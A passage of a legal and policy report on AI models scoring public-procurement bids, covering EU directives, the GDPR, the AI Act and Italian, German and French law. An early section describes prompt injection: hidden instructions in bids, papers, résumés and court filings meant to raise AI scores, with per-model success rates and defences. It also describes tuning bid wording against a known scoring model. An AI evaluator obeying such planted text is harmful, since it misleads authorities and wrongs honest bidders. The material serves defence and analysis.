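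Fluent text can also contain invented facts. In Poland, the construction firm Exdrog submitted the lowest bid, 15.5 million zloty (€3.66 million), for road maintenance in the province of Małopolska. The authority chose it, but rival bidders challenged the decision. The firm was excluded because its AI-generated text cited legal cases that do not exist, according to Notes from Poland's *Firm excluded from Polish road tender after submitting AI-generated bid* (2025). This was an unreliable bid rather than an attack on an AI evaluator, and language models often produce invented citations by accident. The case still shows that rivals are useful checkers, since the authority had apparently missed the problem.

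Using AI to write a bid is not in itself cheating. In October 2025, Italy's Council of State ruled on a tender whose winner had declared that it used ChatGPT. The third-placed company argued that this made the winning bid unreliable. *AI in tenders*, a commentary on the ruling by the law firm Bird & Bird, concludes that AI is "a tool, not a free pass".

### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection is a more direct attack, in which the bidder places text in the bid that the model treats as an instruction, for example to give a high score. This can work because a language model receives the authority's instructions and the bid as one text and does not reliably keep them apart. A person who reads the same file may see nothing unusual.

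Some scientists have already hidden messages to AI reviewers in their papers. In 2025, the journal Nature found such messages in 18 computer-science papers by researchers from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Lrytas' *Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI* (2026), a Lithuanian news article. Some demanded a positive review, and others asked the model not to mention weaknesses. The AI conference ICLR now treats such messages as research misconduct.

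Job applicants do something similar. A study of 200,000 résumés found hidden text in 1% of them, which *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes as instructions. But more than 90% of the hidden material consisted of skills and keywords, according to *В 1% резюме нашли скрытые prompt-инъекции* (Darth Sahara, 2026). If the share is the same when counting résumés, fewer than 200 of the 2,000 suspicious ones contained a command. Bidders could also mislead an evaluator with hidden keywords, for example by listing certificates they don't have.

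The success rate of hidden instructions varies widely between models. Li and colleagues added one hidden instruction to each paper and had the models review it again. The table covers papers that the model had first scored below 8 out of 10, and the ranges span three sets of conference papers.

| Model and release date | Score rose | Score rose to 8 or more |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 25.8–96.4% | 25.8–94.1% |
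| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 29.4–46.2% | 26.5–46.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | 8.8–13.3% | 0–7.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 73.3–74.3% | 62.6–69.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 7.3–13.0% | 0.3–4.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (May 2026) | 73.6–78.6% | 63.3–71.3% |

A recent model is not necessarily a safe one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the newest of the 12 and among the easiest to manipulate.

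The last column makes strict models look safer than they are. GPT-5.4 scored most papers below 8 to begin with, so few were close to that mark. For a tender, it matters more whether the score rises at all, because a difference of less than a point can decide the contract. Some of the increases may be ordinary variation between runs. However, the test used only one fixed instruction, and the most effective wording tried on Gemini 3 Flash controlled the result almost completely. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, and manipulation may succeed less often against them.

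Older success rates can also be misleading when a model would have accepted most submissions anyway. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple hidden instructions led to acceptance rates of up to 100%, but many of the models recommended more than 95% of papers without them.

There is less evidence on defences, and Li and colleagues did not test any. The problem already concerns public offices, which are introducing language models to summarise and check documents from citizens, as Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano note in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*. Screening catches at least some attempts. In May 2026, Galileu, an AI system at a Brazilian labour court, detected a hidden instruction in a filing (Daily Jus, *Prompt Injection*, 2026).

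An authority could also give the model an image of each page, so that its input is roughly what a person would see. That would not stop a visible instruction that looks like ordinary prose. The authority could also score each bid with models from two developers, since the same instruction may work on one and fail on the other. Officials could then closely read any bid with an unusually large gap between its two scores. Manipulation also does less damage if the model only finds relevant passages and a person who has read the bid sets the score.

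### How much should the authority publish?

The more bidders know about the scorer, the better they can tune their bids to it. But publishing the model and its exact instructions would make the evaluation fairer, because bidders could see that the authority had not added secret criteria, and a loser could repeat the evaluation. In Europe, the law also requires the authority to publish its evaluation method.

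If B knows the exact model and instructions, it can generate 100 versions of the same offer, score them all and submit the best one. If the model's average score varies between versions with a standard deviation of half a point because of wording alone, the best version scores about 1.25 points higher than a typical one. B then beats A by about 0.6 points without offering the city anything more. If every bidder does this, the advantage largely cancels out, but the scores then partly measure how much effort each company put into tuning its wording.

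The UK government faces a similar dilemma over prices. Its guidance says that an authority that scores bids against its own cost estimate must tell the bidders, but also warns that a benchmark could distort how they bid. The cycle-path tender near Rome is an extreme example of such distortion.

Secrecy would probably protect the authority less than it seems. Bidders can test their drafts on the few most popular models, which will often include the one the authority uses. A company that gets the instructions from an official or the software supplier would have an advantage over its rivals, whereas publication gives everyone the same information. Secrecy also does little against prompt injection. Li and colleagues used a single instruction that worked on several models without being tailored to any of them.

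As a compromise, an authority could adapt Italy's lottery. It would publish its criteria, weights and scoring guide, along with a list of possible models and instructions, and draw one combination after the deadline. Bidders would know the rules but could not tune their text to a single scorer. After the award, the authority would disclose which combination it had drawn so that losers could check the result. However, models differ so much in how they score the same text that the draw could decide a close tender. Averaging the scores from every combination on the list would avoid this but cost more.

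### What a manipulating bidder risks

Existing law covers much of this conduct. Under Directive 2014/24/EU, an authority can exclude a company that agreed with others to distort competition, which should cover a dummy bid on behalf of a friend. It can also exclude a company that tried to influence its decision unduly, and a hidden instruction seems to count as such an attempt even if it fails. A company that makes false claims about certificates or staff can be excluded even if it was only negligent, provided the misleading information could materially affect the award.

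In the United States, a company can lose the award over a misrepresentation in its proposal if the agency relied on it and it probably had a significant effect on the evaluation. An invented certificate fits this rule well, but a hidden instruction fits it less well because it need not contain a false claim about the company.

Rigging bids can also be a crime. The Turin court sentenced one man to seven years in prison for rigging 94 average-bid auctions and for related crimes.

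Courts have begun to punish hidden instructions in their own proceedings. The Brazilian court fined the two lawyers responsible 84,250 reais, according to Lrytas. In August 2026, a judge in Connecticut barred a plaintiff from filing documents electronically and called the hidden instructions "serious litigation abuse", as SC Media reports in *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026). The attempt could not have worked because the court does not use AI, according to the OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026).

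Intent may be harder to prove in a tender. Companies often hire outside writers or reuse old templates, so a bidder could say it knew nothing about the hidden text. An authority that converts bids into images before scoring them should keep the original files, because the conversion can remove the evidence.

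## Does EU law let a machine choose the winner?

Directive 2014/24/EU allows software to rank bids, and so decide the winner, when only numbers remain to be compared. No provision expressly requires a human to score written quality, but an authority that leaves this scoring entirely to a language model will struggle to meet the directive's general rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act are better known for regulating automated decisions, but they add little. The GDPR protects people, while most bidders are companies, and the AI Act does not list procurement among its high-risk uses.

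The directive applies to contracts above a certain value, which in 2026 is €5,404,000 for building works and, for a city, €216,000 for most goods and services. It therefore covers the help-desk tender. Utilities and concessions have their own directives (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Smaller contracts fall mainly under national law, but the EU treaties still require equal treatment and transparency if a contract is likely to interest companies from other member states.

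### Ranking by numbers

Article 35 allows electronic auctions, the online bidding rounds that Kazakhstan and Ukraine also use. The authority must first evaluate every bid in full, using the published criteria and weights. It then invites all admissible bidders at once, sends each the result of its own evaluation, and gives them the formula the software will use to re-rank the bids. The auction can start no sooner than two working days later. Bidders must be able to see their rank at any moment, but not who their rivals are. When the auction closes, the authority awards the contract based on the result.

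Only features that are "quantifiable and can be expressed in figures or percentages" may change during the auction. In the help-desk tender, these might be the price and the technician's response time in hours. The staffing plan would keep the score it received before the auction.

Suppose the panel gives A 52 quality points and B 55, and the city then holds an auction on price alone. If A is cheaper, B still wins as long as its price is less than about 8.1% higher. If A stays at 1,000,000 euros, B takes the lead by cutting its price from 1,100,000 to 1,081,000. Nobody at the city has a say when the software selects the winner, but the panel had already decided that B's better plan was worth that 8.1%.

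Article 35 bars authorities from auctioning certain services and works that consist of "intellectual performances", such as the design of a building, because automatic methods cannot rank them.

An unusually low bid also interrupts automated scoring. Under Article 69, the authority must ask the company to explain a price that appears abnormally low, and it may reject the bid only if the evidence does not account for the price. In *Lombardini and Mantovani* (2001), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, accepted the use of a formula to identify suspicious bids, but not to reject them before the companies had explained themselves. Italy therefore allows automatic rejection of large discounts only for contracts below the EU thresholds. If C's bid of 800,000 euros looked abnormally low, software could flag it and request an explanation, but a person or a machine would then have to judge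 the answer.

### Must a human score quality?

Article 35 could be read to mean that a human must assess anything not expressed in numbers. The directive's preamble supports this reading. It limits auctions to elements that suit automatic evaluation "without any intervention or appreciation by the contracting authority", which implies that other elements need the authority's judgment. Article 67 also supports it, since the authority must find the best offer from its own point of view. A city that copies a model's assessment of the staffing plans without forming its own has arguably not met that requirement.

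Osborne Clarke's *Regulated public procurement* describes a similar idea, the "humanity reserve", which is gaining acceptance. Under this idea, technology may assist, but it may not decide where the law requires the contracting body to make an assessment and take responsibility for it.

However, this inference is weaker than it looks as a reading of the directive. Article 35 governs auctions, and its limits make sense for auctions whether a person or a machine does the scoring. A company with only minutes to revise its offer needs to know in advance how each change would affect its score, and it can calculate this for a change in price but not for a change in written text. In an ordinary tender, companies don't need to make this calculation because they submit their bids only once.

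The directive requires human evaluators only in design contests, where architects, for example, compete with plans. Article 81 says the jury must be made up "exclusively of natural persons" who are independent of the participants. The directive has no equivalent rule for the panel in an ordinary tender. This difference gives a lawyer defending a model a fairly weak argument that the legislature chose not to require humans there, because the jury rule was presumably meant to keep out firms and institutions, and the same words were already in the 2004 directive.

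A city could not get around Article 35 by having a model give each staffing plan a numerical score. The plan itself would still not be quantifiable, and bidders could not use a formula to work out their new rank.

The Court's treatment of outside experts is a better guide, because an authority that relies on an expert also adopts a judgment it did not make itself. In *SIAC Construction* (C-19/00, 2001), Mayo County Council in Ireland had passed over the lowest bidder because its consulting engineer expected a rival's bid to cost less in the end. The Court held that an authority may do this if it states the criterion clearly in the notice or the contract documents and the expert's opinion rests, in all essential points, on objective factors considered relevant in good professional practice.

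Neither condition mentions a human, but in 2001 there was no reason to raise the issue. A language model would have difficulty meeting the second condition. In the Swedish grant study, a model agreed with the reviewers at least as closely when it saw only the title and summary, so a score can look right without resting on the factors that are supposed to justify it. The model's written reasons don't prove that the score rests on those factors, because the model generates them as it generates any other text.

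The city could collect better evidence by changing one thing at a time. If it deletes the weekend cover from B's bid, the score for service hours should fall. If it changes only the company's name or the order of the bids, the scores should stay the same. The city can reasonably argue that a model meets the *SIAC* standard if it has passed many such tests on old bids, but not if nobody has tested it.

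### Equal treatment and criteria that someone can verify

Article 18 requires authorities to treat companies equally and to act transparently and proportionately. The Court has consistently defined equal treatment as treating comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless doing otherwise is objectively justified. If a model gives the same text a higher score when it appears first, the authority is treating comparable bids differently without objective justification.

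The order in which human panels read bids also affects their scores. Tired evaluators are probably harsher, or more careless, with the last bid of the day. A losing bidder can rarely prove this, because the panel can't forget the bids and read them again in a different order. With a model, an expert can rerun the scoring on the same bids in a different order. A city that uses a model may therefore have the same legal duty as before but face much more evidence against it.

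The supplier of the model can also create unequal treatment. Article 24 requires authorities to deal with conflicts of interest among their own staff and the staff of a "procurement service provider" who may influence the outcome. The directive's definition of such providers includes suppliers of technical infrastructure for awarding contracts, so it probably covers a company that runs a scoring platform. If that company also sold bid-writing help to A, the city would have to deal with the conflict.

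Article 67 bans criteria that give the authority an unrestricted choice, so a notice that gave 60 points for "quality as determined by our AI system" would almost certainly break it. Under *SIAC*, all reasonably well-informed and normally diligent bidders must be able to understand a criterion in the same way, and bidders cannot tell from a reference to a model what they should offer. The city has to describe what it wants in a staffing plan, whether a person or an AI system scores it.

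The same article requires authorities to be able to verify what bidders claim. This rule comes from *EVN and Wienstrom* (C-448/01, 2003), a case about an Austrian tender for electricity. The authority gave a 45% weighting to the amount of renewable power on offer but asked for no proof of its source. The Court held that an authority breaches equal treatment if it sets a criterion that it neither intends nor is able to check.

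A city repeats the Austrian mistake if it lets a model reward B's promise of weekend cover without asking for evidence. Article 67 also requires the authority to verify the information effectively when in doubt. The model's only input is what the bidder wrote, so the city needs another source, such as a register, a referee or a telephone call.

### What the city must publish and what it must fix

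EU law requires a contracting authority to publish its award criteria and their weights, but generally not the method it uses to score bids. In *TNS Dimarso* (C-6/15, 2016), the Flemish Region had held a tender for a housing survey, with 50 points for quality and 50 for price. Its panel graded quality as high, satisfactory or low, a scale that the tender documents did not mention, and a losing bidder, TNS Dimarso, objected. The Court held that the region did not have to disclose the method in advance. National law or the authority's own tender documents may require it to disclose more.

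The Court held that the method may not change the criteria or their weights, and that the authority must in principle settle it before opening the bids, to avoid any risk of favouritism. The authority may settle it later only if it can show why it could not do so earlier.

*ATI EAC* (C-331/04, 2005), an older judgment, helps to separate method from criteria. A jury had divided the points for one criterion among its published sub-headings after companies had submitted their bids. The Court permitted this if the division did not alter the criteria, did not discriminate, and contained nothing that could have changed how companies prepared their bids. The last condition matters most for the instructions given to an AI model.

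If the city tells the model to quote a passage before giving a score, no company would have written a different bid had it known. But if the city tells the model to rate a staffing plan as excellent only if it names a substitute for every shift, the city must publish that instruction, because A would surely have named substitutes had it known. An instruction to reward "proximity to users" amounts to a new criterion, which the city may not use unless it was in the tender documents.

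These judgments concern human evaluators. Applied to a model, they would probably lead to the following duties:

| Part of the evaluation | Publish in the tender documents? | Fix before opening the bids? |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and weights | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions that would have changed what companies offered | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions about procedure, such as quoting a passage | No | Yes |
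| Model, version and settings | Probably not | Yes |
| Number of runs and how to combine them | Probably not | Yes |

Whether knowing the exact model would have affected the bid is open to dispute. The bidder could have tuned its text to the model, which in a sense would have affected the bid. The counterargument is that tuning changes the wording rather than the offer, and that a company has no right to know the tastes of the people on a panel either.

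The duty to fix the model in advance matters because an official who favours B could otherwise open the bids, try several models, keep one that puts B first and defend it as a reputable product. Sunkavalli's essay data suggested that different models' scores for the same text vary by about 3.5 points on the help-desk tender's quality scale, even after adjusting for each model's overall strictness. If the models' deviations are independent and normally distributed, each model has about a 45% chance of putting B ahead of A, and the chance that at least one of five does so is about 95%.

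A cloud provider can replace a model without changing its name, so fixing the name is not enough. *SIAC* requires an authority to interpret its criteria the same way throughout the procedure and apply them uniformly to all bidders. If the old version scored bidder A and the new one scored bidder B, the city has probably breached both duties, even if it did not know about the change. The remedy is to rescore every bid with one version. If the provider has withdrawn the original, the city could try to rely on the exception in *TNS Dimarso* for authorities that could not settle their method in time. But a court might not be sympathetic, because the city could have avoided the problem by choosing a model that it can store.

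The rule that a method may not change the weights could also apply to models that bunch their quality scores, since price then has more influence than the notice suggests. A challenger would have to overcome the objections that human panels bunch their scores too and that the city formally applied the published weights. The challenger's argument is stronger if the city knew about the bunching from earlier tests and did nothing.

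### Why the GDPR misses most bidders

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a public contract is surely significant enough, but the regulation protects natural persons, and its preamble expressly excludes data about companies that are legal persons. A limited company that loses a bid therefore cannot invoke Article 22.

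The staff named in their bids can't easily do so either, because the award decision concerns the company that employs them. A project manager's CV is still personal data, so the city needs a legal basis for feeding it to a model and must handle it properly.

Cities also buy from sole traders, such as self-employed translators, surveyors and architects, and Article 22 covers them like any other individual. Their bids are probably personal data, even if they discuss only the work. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), the Court held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data, and a scored bid is fairly similar to a marked exam.

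An authority that has an official approve the model's scores may still fall under Article 22, given the ruling in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid the rule by dividing a decision into two steps.

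In a points-based tender, adding up the scores determines the award. If a software company supplies the quality scores and the official adds them to the price points without reading the bids, the city draws on those scores about as strongly as it can. The judgment concerned a score from a separate organisation, but its reasoning should also apply when the city runs the model itself. An official who reads the bids and sometimes changes the scores is in a much better position, although the Court did not say how much influence a score may have before it becomes the decision.

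The exceptions in Article 22 do not suit tenders well. One allows an automated decision that is necessary for entering into a contract with the person, but a panel could score the bids instead. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the article so that the availability of a human alternative would no longer matter. Another exception is explicit consent, but consent has to be free, and a company that must agree to compete has little choice. The third applies when a national or EU law authorises the decision and includes suitable safeguards.

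If an automated decision about a sole trader is lawful on the basis of a contract or consent, the trader can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the result. They can also ask how the system used their data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice required an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, which a formula alone would not provide.

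One sole trader among ten bidders may affect how the city evaluates all ten bids. If a person reviewed only the sole trader's bid, the city would be using a different method for the other nine, which is hard to reconcile with Article 18. The simplest way to comply with both laws is to have people review every bid. A city may have to plan for this from the start, because it often cannot know in advance whether a sole trader will compete.

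### Where the AI Act places procurement

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for certain uses, listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and the courts. Public procurement is not on the list. Osborne Clarke states that the Act classifies procurement as high-risk, but the annex does not support this.

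A few tenders might still fall under the annex's employment heading, which extends to "access to self-employment" and covers systems for selecting natural persons. The heading arguably covers a court's use of AI to choose individual freelance interpreters through a tender, but it does not cover a tool that scores companies' bids for a help desk.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The public body using the system must assign competent staff to oversee it and keep any logs it controls. The Act originally applied these duties to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on amendments that move the date to 2 December 2027. The duties do not apply to ordinary bid scoring under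 either date.

Rule-based evaluation usually falls outside the Act, because the definition of an AI system does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A language model that scores bids is an AI system, but the authority using it has few duties under the Act beyond general ones, such as taking measures to help its staff understand the technology.

In *Where does the proposed EU AI Act place procurement?* (2021), the procurement-law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells criticised this arrangement. He called the proposal's approach to procurement "extremely light-touch" because it left such uses to voluntary codes of conduct that nobody had yet written, and he saw this as part of a wider focus on the private sector. The final Act kept the voluntary codes. His *Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, which followed the near-final text and mainly concerns buying AI,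 still described the public sector's acquisition and use of AI as "largely unregulated".

Part of this criticism has a reasonable answer. The Act's list mostly concerns harm to individuals, such as a person refused a benefit or a job. A losing bidder is typically a company with lawyers, and procurement law already gives it published criteria, reasons for the result and a pause in which to challenge it, which is more protection than many people affected by the listed uses have.

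But those protections apply only after the event, and only if someone complains. Nothing in the directive or the AI Act specifically obliges a city to measure a model's accuracy before using it to score bids for a contract worth millions. The criticism is most convincing on this point, because there has been so little testing on real bids. A city can partly fill the gap through its contract with the software supplier. Osborne Clarke points to standard clauses for buying AI, published in March 2025, that cover explainability, audits and human control, but they help only if the city chooses to include them.

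The Commission cannot easily add procurement to the AI Act's high-risk list on its own. It can add uses only within the areas already listed, so a new area for procurement would need legislation. The Act requires the Commission to consider by August 2028 whether new areas are necessary.

### The proposed Public Procurement Act

The regulation that the European Commission proposed on 9 September 2026 to replace the directive is a more direct opportunity to address AI that evaluates bids. A regulation applies directly in every member state, without national laws to transpose it. Neither the Commission's questions and answers on the proposal nor its press release, which Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser* (2026) reproduces, mentions such AI. The automation they describe concerns the companies, before and around the evaluation.

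The planned digital marketplace would connect national purchasing platforms, and companies would enter their essential data only once. Buyers could then check automatically whether any grounds for exclusion apply. The European Commission estimates that the marketplace could save public buyers €220 million a year, or about €700 per procedure. The press release lists only €80 million in savings for public buyers from the whole reform, perhaps because other parts of the reform would cost them money.

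Under the current directive, an automatic check may find a ground for exclusion but often cannot decide whether to exclude the bidder. The authority usually has to consider how serious the misconduct was and whether the company has since reformed. In *Tim* (C-395/18, 2020), the Court rejected an Italian rule that automatically excluded a bidder for its subcontractor's breach, because the bidder should have had a chance to show that it was still reliable. A marketplace can therefore display a red mark beside a company's name, but automatically deleting the company's bid would be incompatible with this approach.

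A buyer could meet the proposed minimum weight for quality (30%, or 50% for labour-intensive contracts) without human evaluators, by using only criteria that a formula can score. Buyers would have full discretion over which quality criteria to use, so a city could fill the 30% with response times, years of guarantee and energy consumption. Kazakhstan already does something similar for turnkey construction. The minimum might even lead authorities that are short of evaluators to choose criteria they can count. Under a "comply or explain" rule, a buyer could also depart from the minimum by explaining how it will otherwise ensure quality, for instance through minimum requirements.

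Another change would reduce the number of procedures from five to three and let public buyers negotiate with bidders in all of them, which would complicate automated evaluation. If A and B both revised their plans after negotiations, the city would have to evaluate the new versions with the same model and instructions as before to treat the bidders consistently. A company that had seen its first scores would also know more about what the model scores highly.

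The proposal gives buyers more freedom and tries to balance this with better data. It would require proportionate measures against fraud, favouritism, collusion and conflicts of interest, including tools such as Arachne+, which mines data and assigns risk scores. High-risk procedures would need electronic integrity declarations. Arachne+ is meant to help detect and prevent irregularities and does not compare bids, but a company could still lose a contract if officials treated its risk score as proof.

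The Parliament and the Council now have to negotiate the text. *Public Procurement Act* (2026), a statement from the Free Software Foundation Europe, reports that it was still with them on 29 October 2026. The 2014 directive continues to govern tenders until the two institutions adopt the regulation and it enters into force.

The negotiators could still add rules on automated evaluation. FSFE wants the right to use, study, share and improve software to guide all public software purchases. Its proposal is about dependence on suppliers rather than fair tenders, but a right to study scoring software would help a city find out why its model scored B higher. For a language model, the city would also need the exact version and the instructions it was given, since the surrounding program code shows little about how the model reaches a score.

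## What do national laws in Europe require of automated awards?

Italy, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom all let contracting authorities use software to evaluate bids. In all but the United Kingdom, procurement rules require people to score quality or choose the winner in many tenders. These rules do more to prevent automated awards than the better-known laws on automated administration. The United Kingdom has no such rule, but its courts have been strict with authorities that could not explain their scores.

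None of the five countries seems to have a published judgment on an award that AI scored, so the table gives the closest ruling.

| | Is automation allowed? | Must a human decide? | What must the authority disclose? | Closest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Yes, and the law encourages it | Yes | Use of automation, its logic and a list of tools | AI may help with legal research, but an official evaluates and decides |
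| Germany | Yes | Normally two officials | Reasons for the result, but nothing specific to software | The record must explain each quality grade (2017) |
| France | Yes, with limits on self-learning systems | A committee, in large local tenders | Probably how the algorithm treated the bidder, on request | An authority must be able to explain its algorithm (2018) |
| Spain | Yes, expressly for some small contracts | Experts, if judgment outweighs formulas | The body responsible for the system | The state had to release a program's source code (2025) |
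| United Kingdom | Yes, without specific rules | No express rule | Scores and reasons | A court corrected the scores itself (2016) |

### Italy

Italy has the most detailed law, which grew out of a dispute about teachers. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country. Some highly ranked teachers were assigned far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted, and the ministry could not explain why.

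In judgment 2270/2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that the ministry could automate a large, standardised task that involved no discretion. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule that people had written in mathematical form. The ministry therefore had to disclose who wrote it, how it set priorities and which data it used, and a judge had to be able to review it. The teachers who challenged the process won because it was opaque.

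Judgment 8472/2019, eight months later, saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions. It set three conditions, which the 2023 Public Contracts Code then adopted for procurement. ANAC's *Newsletter n. 7/2023* (2023) reproduces them in the text of Article 30:

- Every company has the right to know that an automated process is making decisions about it, and to receive meaningful information about the logic.
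- A human must contribute to the decision and be able to check, confirm or refute the automated result.
- The authority must take technical and organisational measures to prevent discrimination between companies.

These conditions apply directly to tenders. The court had based the second on the GDPR, which protects individuals, but the Code extends it to companies. An Italian bidder therefore has a protection that most bidders lack under the GDPR.

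The Code also encourages automation. Under Article 19, authorities are to use automated procedures to evaluate bids where possible, depending on the type of tender, and Article 30 explicitly mentions AI. Each authority must publish a list of the tools it uses, so a losing bidder can at least see whether there is one to ask about.

The hardest condition in Article 30 for a language model to meet may be that an authority buying or developing a tool must secure access to its source code, its documentation and anything else needed to understand how it works. Benelli (2025), in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza*, notes that the general rules on public software are looser and let an authority choose between open-source and proprietary products. Taken literally, Article 30 seems to rule out a commercial model whose developer keeps the code secret. An open-weight model that the authority runs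 itself would come closer to complying.

Even the full source code might not explain a score. The Council of State noted in its report on the draft Code that tenders mostly used simple "if..., then..." algorithms, according to *L'impiego dell'intelligenza artificiale nel giudizio di anomalia dell'offerta* (Genuessi, 2025). The source code of such a program fully explains the result. Genuessi points out that when a system learns from data, its decision remains very hard to reconstruct afterwards. A court could accept test results as "meaningful information", or find that a language model cannot meet the condition at all.

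Article 30 alone might permit a model to score the bids as long as an official could overrule it, but two other rules are stricter. Where quality counts towards the award, Article 93 of the Code requires the authority to appoint an evaluation panel of up to five experts. The 2025 AI law, Law 132/2025, allows public bodies to use AI only to support their decisions, and the person who decides remains solely responsible. In the help-desk tender, a model could therefore summarise the staffing plans or suggest scores, but the panel would have to score the plans itself. In a price-only tender, software could rank the bids and an official could confirm the result.

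Recent rulings take the same approach. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Appalti*, a regional administrative court accepted that the official in charge of a tender may use AI for research and case-law references, but left evaluation and decision to the official. This is the most relevant Italian ruling so far, though it concerns a much smaller task than scoring.

Other courts have reached similar views outside procurement, so their rulings apply only by analogy. In August 2026, the administrative court in Bari said that AI may help produce administrative acts only in a "servant" role. Zazoom's *Il Tar Puglia dà il via libera all'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports that the case concerned the conversion of a farmhouse and that the court dismissed it on procedural grounds, which makes the remark less authoritative. Giovanni Caputi, the judge behind a ruling on algorithms in public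 recruitment, similarly says in La Stampa's *Concorsi e algoritmi digitali nel mirino* that a human must supervise the system and is responsible for its errors.

### How closely would an Italian judge look?

Italian judges rarely overturn a panel's scores. For example, the Lazio administrative court rejected the challenge to the winning bidder that had declared its use of ChatGPT (judgment 4546/2025), before the dispute reached the Council of State. Romeo Gestioni, which had come third in the tender for cleaning health-service buildings in Umbria, argued that the winner, Dussmann, could not deliver the AI tools it had promised, and that Dussmann's other costs would be €4.5 million instead of the stated €1.63 million.

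Much of Romeo's evidence was answers its lawyers had obtained from ChatGPT. The court found this evidence too generic, because Dussmann had offered a specific use of AI for statistics and data processing. The court also refused to replace the panel's judgment with Romeo's. Under settled case law, judges correct quality scores only if the scores are plainly illogical, unreasonable or factually wrong.

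The case concerned AI in a bid, but it also matters for AI that scores bids. A losing bidder will probably not persuade an Italian court by putting the rival bids through a chatbot and getting a different winner. It would need evidence about the system the authority used.

A model's scores probably do not deserve the same deference as a panel's. Genuessi explains that judges defer to the panel because it is the competent technical body. They defer most when the panel compares bids in pairs. If the authority has applied that method correctly, the panel's preferences count as the reasons. If the same rule covered a model, the authority would have to explain almost nothing.

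However, the Council of State describes these preferences as the subjective judgments of panel members and allows a challenge if a comparison is fundamentally unreliable in technical terms. A bidder would have a strong case if they could show that the model picked a different winner when the bids appeared in reverse order.

To run such a test, the bidder needs the records quickly. Article 36 of the Code requires the authority to give the remaining bidders access to the winning bid, the minutes and the data behind the award when it announces the winner. This should include a model's output and instructions. If the authority redacts parts as confidential, a bidder has only ten days to challenge the redactions.

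The administrative court in Milan applied this deadline to a company called Bioh, according to Consiglio di Stato (2026), a ruling by the Council of State's plenary session. Bioh had come second in a tender for water filters and legionella sampling. The health authority published a redacted copy of the winner's technical bid on 22 October 2025, and Bioh sued on 18 November. The Milan court held that it was too late to demand the full version, and Bioh appealed. A bidder would be wise to act within the ten days if an authority redacted a model's instructions to protect the software supplier. The bidder could rely on judgment 8472/2019, which held that companies supplying tools for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that comes with it.

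Bidders must now also disclose their own use of AI. ANAC's *Delibera n. 148 del 1° aprile 2026* (2026) updated the anti-corruption authority's model tender rules for services and supplies. Furcolo (2026) explains that the standard documents include declarations on AI for the first time. These declarations build on a provision in the AI law that lets professionals such as engineers use AI only to support their own intellectual work and requires them to tell the client.

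### Germany

Germany's general rule on automated decisions does not directly govern awards. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows an administrative act to be fully automated only if a law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. In German law, an award is the authority's acceptance of a company's offer, which creates an ordinary private-law contract, so it is not an administrative act.

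Section 35a is therefore relevant only by analogy. If a court applied the section's reasoning, a model could not score staffing plans on its own, because scoring quality involves a wide margin of judgment. Sorting bids by price involves no such judgment, but fully automating it would still require a law that permits this.

Section 58 of Germany's Procurement Regulation (VgV) is less well known but does apply directly. Under it, at least two representatives of the authority should normally take part in award decisions for most goods and services above the EU thresholds. The word "normally" allows exceptions, but a city would need a good reason to have no one take part. German review bodies also let authorities use outside consultants, provided the authority makes the final decision itself. A city that approved a model's ranking without reading it would have trouble showing that it had made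 the decision itself.

German law does not specifically require an authority to tell bidders that it used software. The authority must, however, tell losing bidders why it rejected their bids and document the procedure. In 2017 the Federal Court of Justice set a demanding standard for that documentation in a case about quality scores that worked like school grades (X ZB 3/17). The court allowed an authority to use such grades without explaining beforehand exactly what would earn each one, but the authority has to document which specific qualities of the bids affected the grades, and with what weight. Review bodies can then check whether the grades are plausible in comparison with one another.

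A language model can easily write such an explanation for every grade. But, as under the *SIAC* judgment, the city would need tests to show that the explanation matches what produced the grade.

### France

France permits automated administrative decisions more readily than Germany, but requires the authority to understand its algorithm. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Constitutional Council upheld, on several conditions, a data-protection law that allowed administrations to base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. The authority must tell people about the algorithm and be able to explain, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm treated them. People must also be able to appeal to the administration. An algorithm that can revise its own rules may not be the sole basis of a decision without the authority's control and validation.

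Most language models would probably meet this last condition, because a model with a fixed version does not change its rules while it scores bids, although a cloud provider may replace the model. The duty to explain is a greater obstacle, because neither the city nor the developer can fully trace why a model gave B 55 points instead of 56.

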